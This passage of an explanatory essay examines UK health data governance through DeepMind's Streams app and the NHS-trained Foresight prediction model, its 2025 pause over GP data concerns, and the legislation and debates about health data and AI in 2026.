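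A secure research environment would have solved only part of the Streams problem. DeepMind could have used one to check the NHS formula on records without names, but not to check whether the right patient's result appeared on the right doctor's phone. Once live, an app like Streams also needs some identifiable data outside that environment.

### Foresight

The hardest test of the newer rules so far came from Foresight, an AI model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on NHS records. Unlike Streams, Foresight learns from millions of medical histories to predict what will happen to a patient next, much as a phone suggests the next word of a message. If a record shows high blood pressure, then diabetes, then a fall in kidney function, the model estimates the likelihood of a heart attack or another diagnosis.

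According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the records covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model. When NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre involved in the project, announced the model on 7 May 2025, it stressed that the work took place entirely inside NHS England's secure environment.

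Four weeks later, NHS England halted the project. The training data included GP records that the health service had collected for Covid-19 research, and a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told it about this use. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) quotes the association's David Wrigley, who said it was unclear whether the researchers had followed the correct processes. RCGP (2025) noted that GPs are the data controllers for their patients' records, so they have to be sure nobody uses the records beyond the agreed purpose.

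NHS England replied that the GPs' own advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement. medConfidential objected in its complaint that the group had discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, while work on Foresight began in 2023. These statements can both be true, because the group had looked at a broad programme on Covid-19 and heart disease, and the researchers later started Foresight under the same agreement. The 2015 contract for Streams was similarly too broad.

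Removing names did not make the records anonymous. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children. NHS England removes her name, address, date of birth and NHS number, but keeps the dates on which she gave birth, and that combination of dates is almost certainly unique. Anyone with access to the records who knew her children's birthdays could find hers and read the rest of her medical history. The ICO's guidance treats such data as personal for this reason. In practice the risk was small, because only approved researchers could open the records.

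The newer rules therefore worked in one respect, because the records never left NHS control and NHS England could stop the project by closing off access. The ICO could not have done this as easily in 2017, when DeepMind held its own copy of the records and hospital staff relied on the app. The rules on openness worked badly. An independent review before training would probably have raised the GPs' objection two years earlier, and patients had no realistic way to learn that researchers were using their records for an AI model until the researchers announced it.

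Staff in the secure environment can spot a figure in a table that identifies someone, but they cannot read a model of a huge quantity of numbers, some of which may reproduce parts of a patient's history. NHS England has so far kept Foresight inside the environment, which avoids the problem but means no hospital can use it.

It is still unclear whether anyone broke the law. The ICO does not appear to have published a report, and in September 2025 it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England from a requester, according to ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). The fullest account, medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, is openly hostile to the project. It reports that the ICO treated NHS England as the data controller and accepted that Foresight was Covid research. The researchers published a paper in August 2026, while the project was still on hold.

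### The law in late 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR, and Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters* (2026) reported in April that most of its changes were in force. The Act confirms that commercial work can count as scientific research. It also relaxes an organisation's duty to tell people that it is reusing their data for research, if telling them all would take disproportionate effort. Neither change would have helped the Trust, which said it was providing care, not doing research. The Act also leaves the duty of confidentiality in place.

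Another part of the Act, which may matter more to a future app like Streams, lets ministers set binding technical standards for companies that supply IT to the health service. If these standards make hospital systems able to supply a patient's history on request, the Trust's practical justification for putting a second copy of everyone's records in the app would no longer apply.

Ministers have widened access to the Covid-era GP records that caused the trouble over Foresight. Since 10 February 2026, NHS England has had a legal duty to set up a service that shares them with approved health studies on any subject, according to Gray's paper for its board, *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026). Participants must have given explicit consent, except for some who lack the capacity to give it, and the studies may let other researchers see the data only in a secure environment.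 UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England were the first to seek approval. Doctors' representatives had warned that the change could damage "fragile trust", according to Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025). The new rule would not have authorised Foresight, because 57 million people had not consented to it.

The Health Bill, now before Parliament, would make a larger change by creating a single patient record for everyone in England. PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) argues that patients' rights should be written into the bill. The bill would also abolish NHS England (Collis, *Health Bill threatens to derail Burnham's drive for public control*, 2026). NHS England runs the secure environment and decided to pause Foresight, so its successor will need to be equally willing to stop a project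 that ministers have praised.

GPs were able to object to Foresight because they are legally responsible for their patients' records. In March 2026, the health minister said in a written answer, *General Practitioners* (Ahmed, 2026), that the government would move towards national and regional decisions on access to NHS data for research and planning. This could spare researchers from negotiating with thousands of practices, but it could also take those decisions away from the GPs who raised concerns about Foresight.

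Rules specific to AI are unfinished. In May 2026 the ICO (2026) was still developing a code of practice on AI. In September a national commission found the regulation of healthcare AI inadequate and made 44 recommendations, according to pharmaphorum's *UK review recommends 'L plates' for new healthcare AIs* (2026). The government accepted all of them within weeks, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Streams used a fixed formula, so rules written for AI might not cover an app like it, even though it needed just as much care with patients' records.

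### Whether the rules slow useful tools

Some researchers think the protections now lead to deaths. Cathie Sudlow, a former chief scientist of Health Data Research UK, the charity that arranged the Foresight team's access to the data, told a parliamentary committee that emergency rules had improved access to linked records during the pandemic but that several had since lapsed. She said similar access could do as much good or more against heart disease, cancer and dementia. Her argument is strongest for research on whole populations, because nobody can ask 57 million people for consent and a model trained only on volunteers may work badly for people with rare diseases or from small minorities. Foresight has been idle for well over a year because of a dispute about procedure.

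Caution about sharing records can also harm patients directly. The National Data Guardian has complained that patients arrive for treatment and find their clinician lacks important information held elsewhere. The rules do not require such caution. The seventh Caldicott principle makes sharing information for someone's care as important as protecting it, so a hospital that withholds a patient's allergy record from an emergency doctor has misunderstood its duties.

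In 2017, the ICO said that the Royal Free's failings had been avoidable and that the Trust could correct them without giving up the project. The facts support this, since the Trust had about 16 months between the transfer and the launch, easily enough time to write to patients and prepare a smaller test file.

The reply is less complete for Foresight. medConfidential argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that researchers can test a model where it was built and export what they learn from it. During the pandemic, doctors did not need a copy of anyone's data to act on the finding that the drug dexamethasone helped some Covid patients. This works for findings about treatments, but a hospital that wants to run a model on its own patients needs the model itself, and the NHS has no settled way to decide when such a model is safe to release.

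Most of Foresight's delay came from its team never applying to the independent advisory group. After the pause, other projects under the same agreement did apply. By medConfidential's account, the group rejected most of them at first and later let eight proceed once their researchers had improved the applications. If Foresight's team had applied in 2023, the project might have lost a few months, and the GPs would have had their say before the training began.
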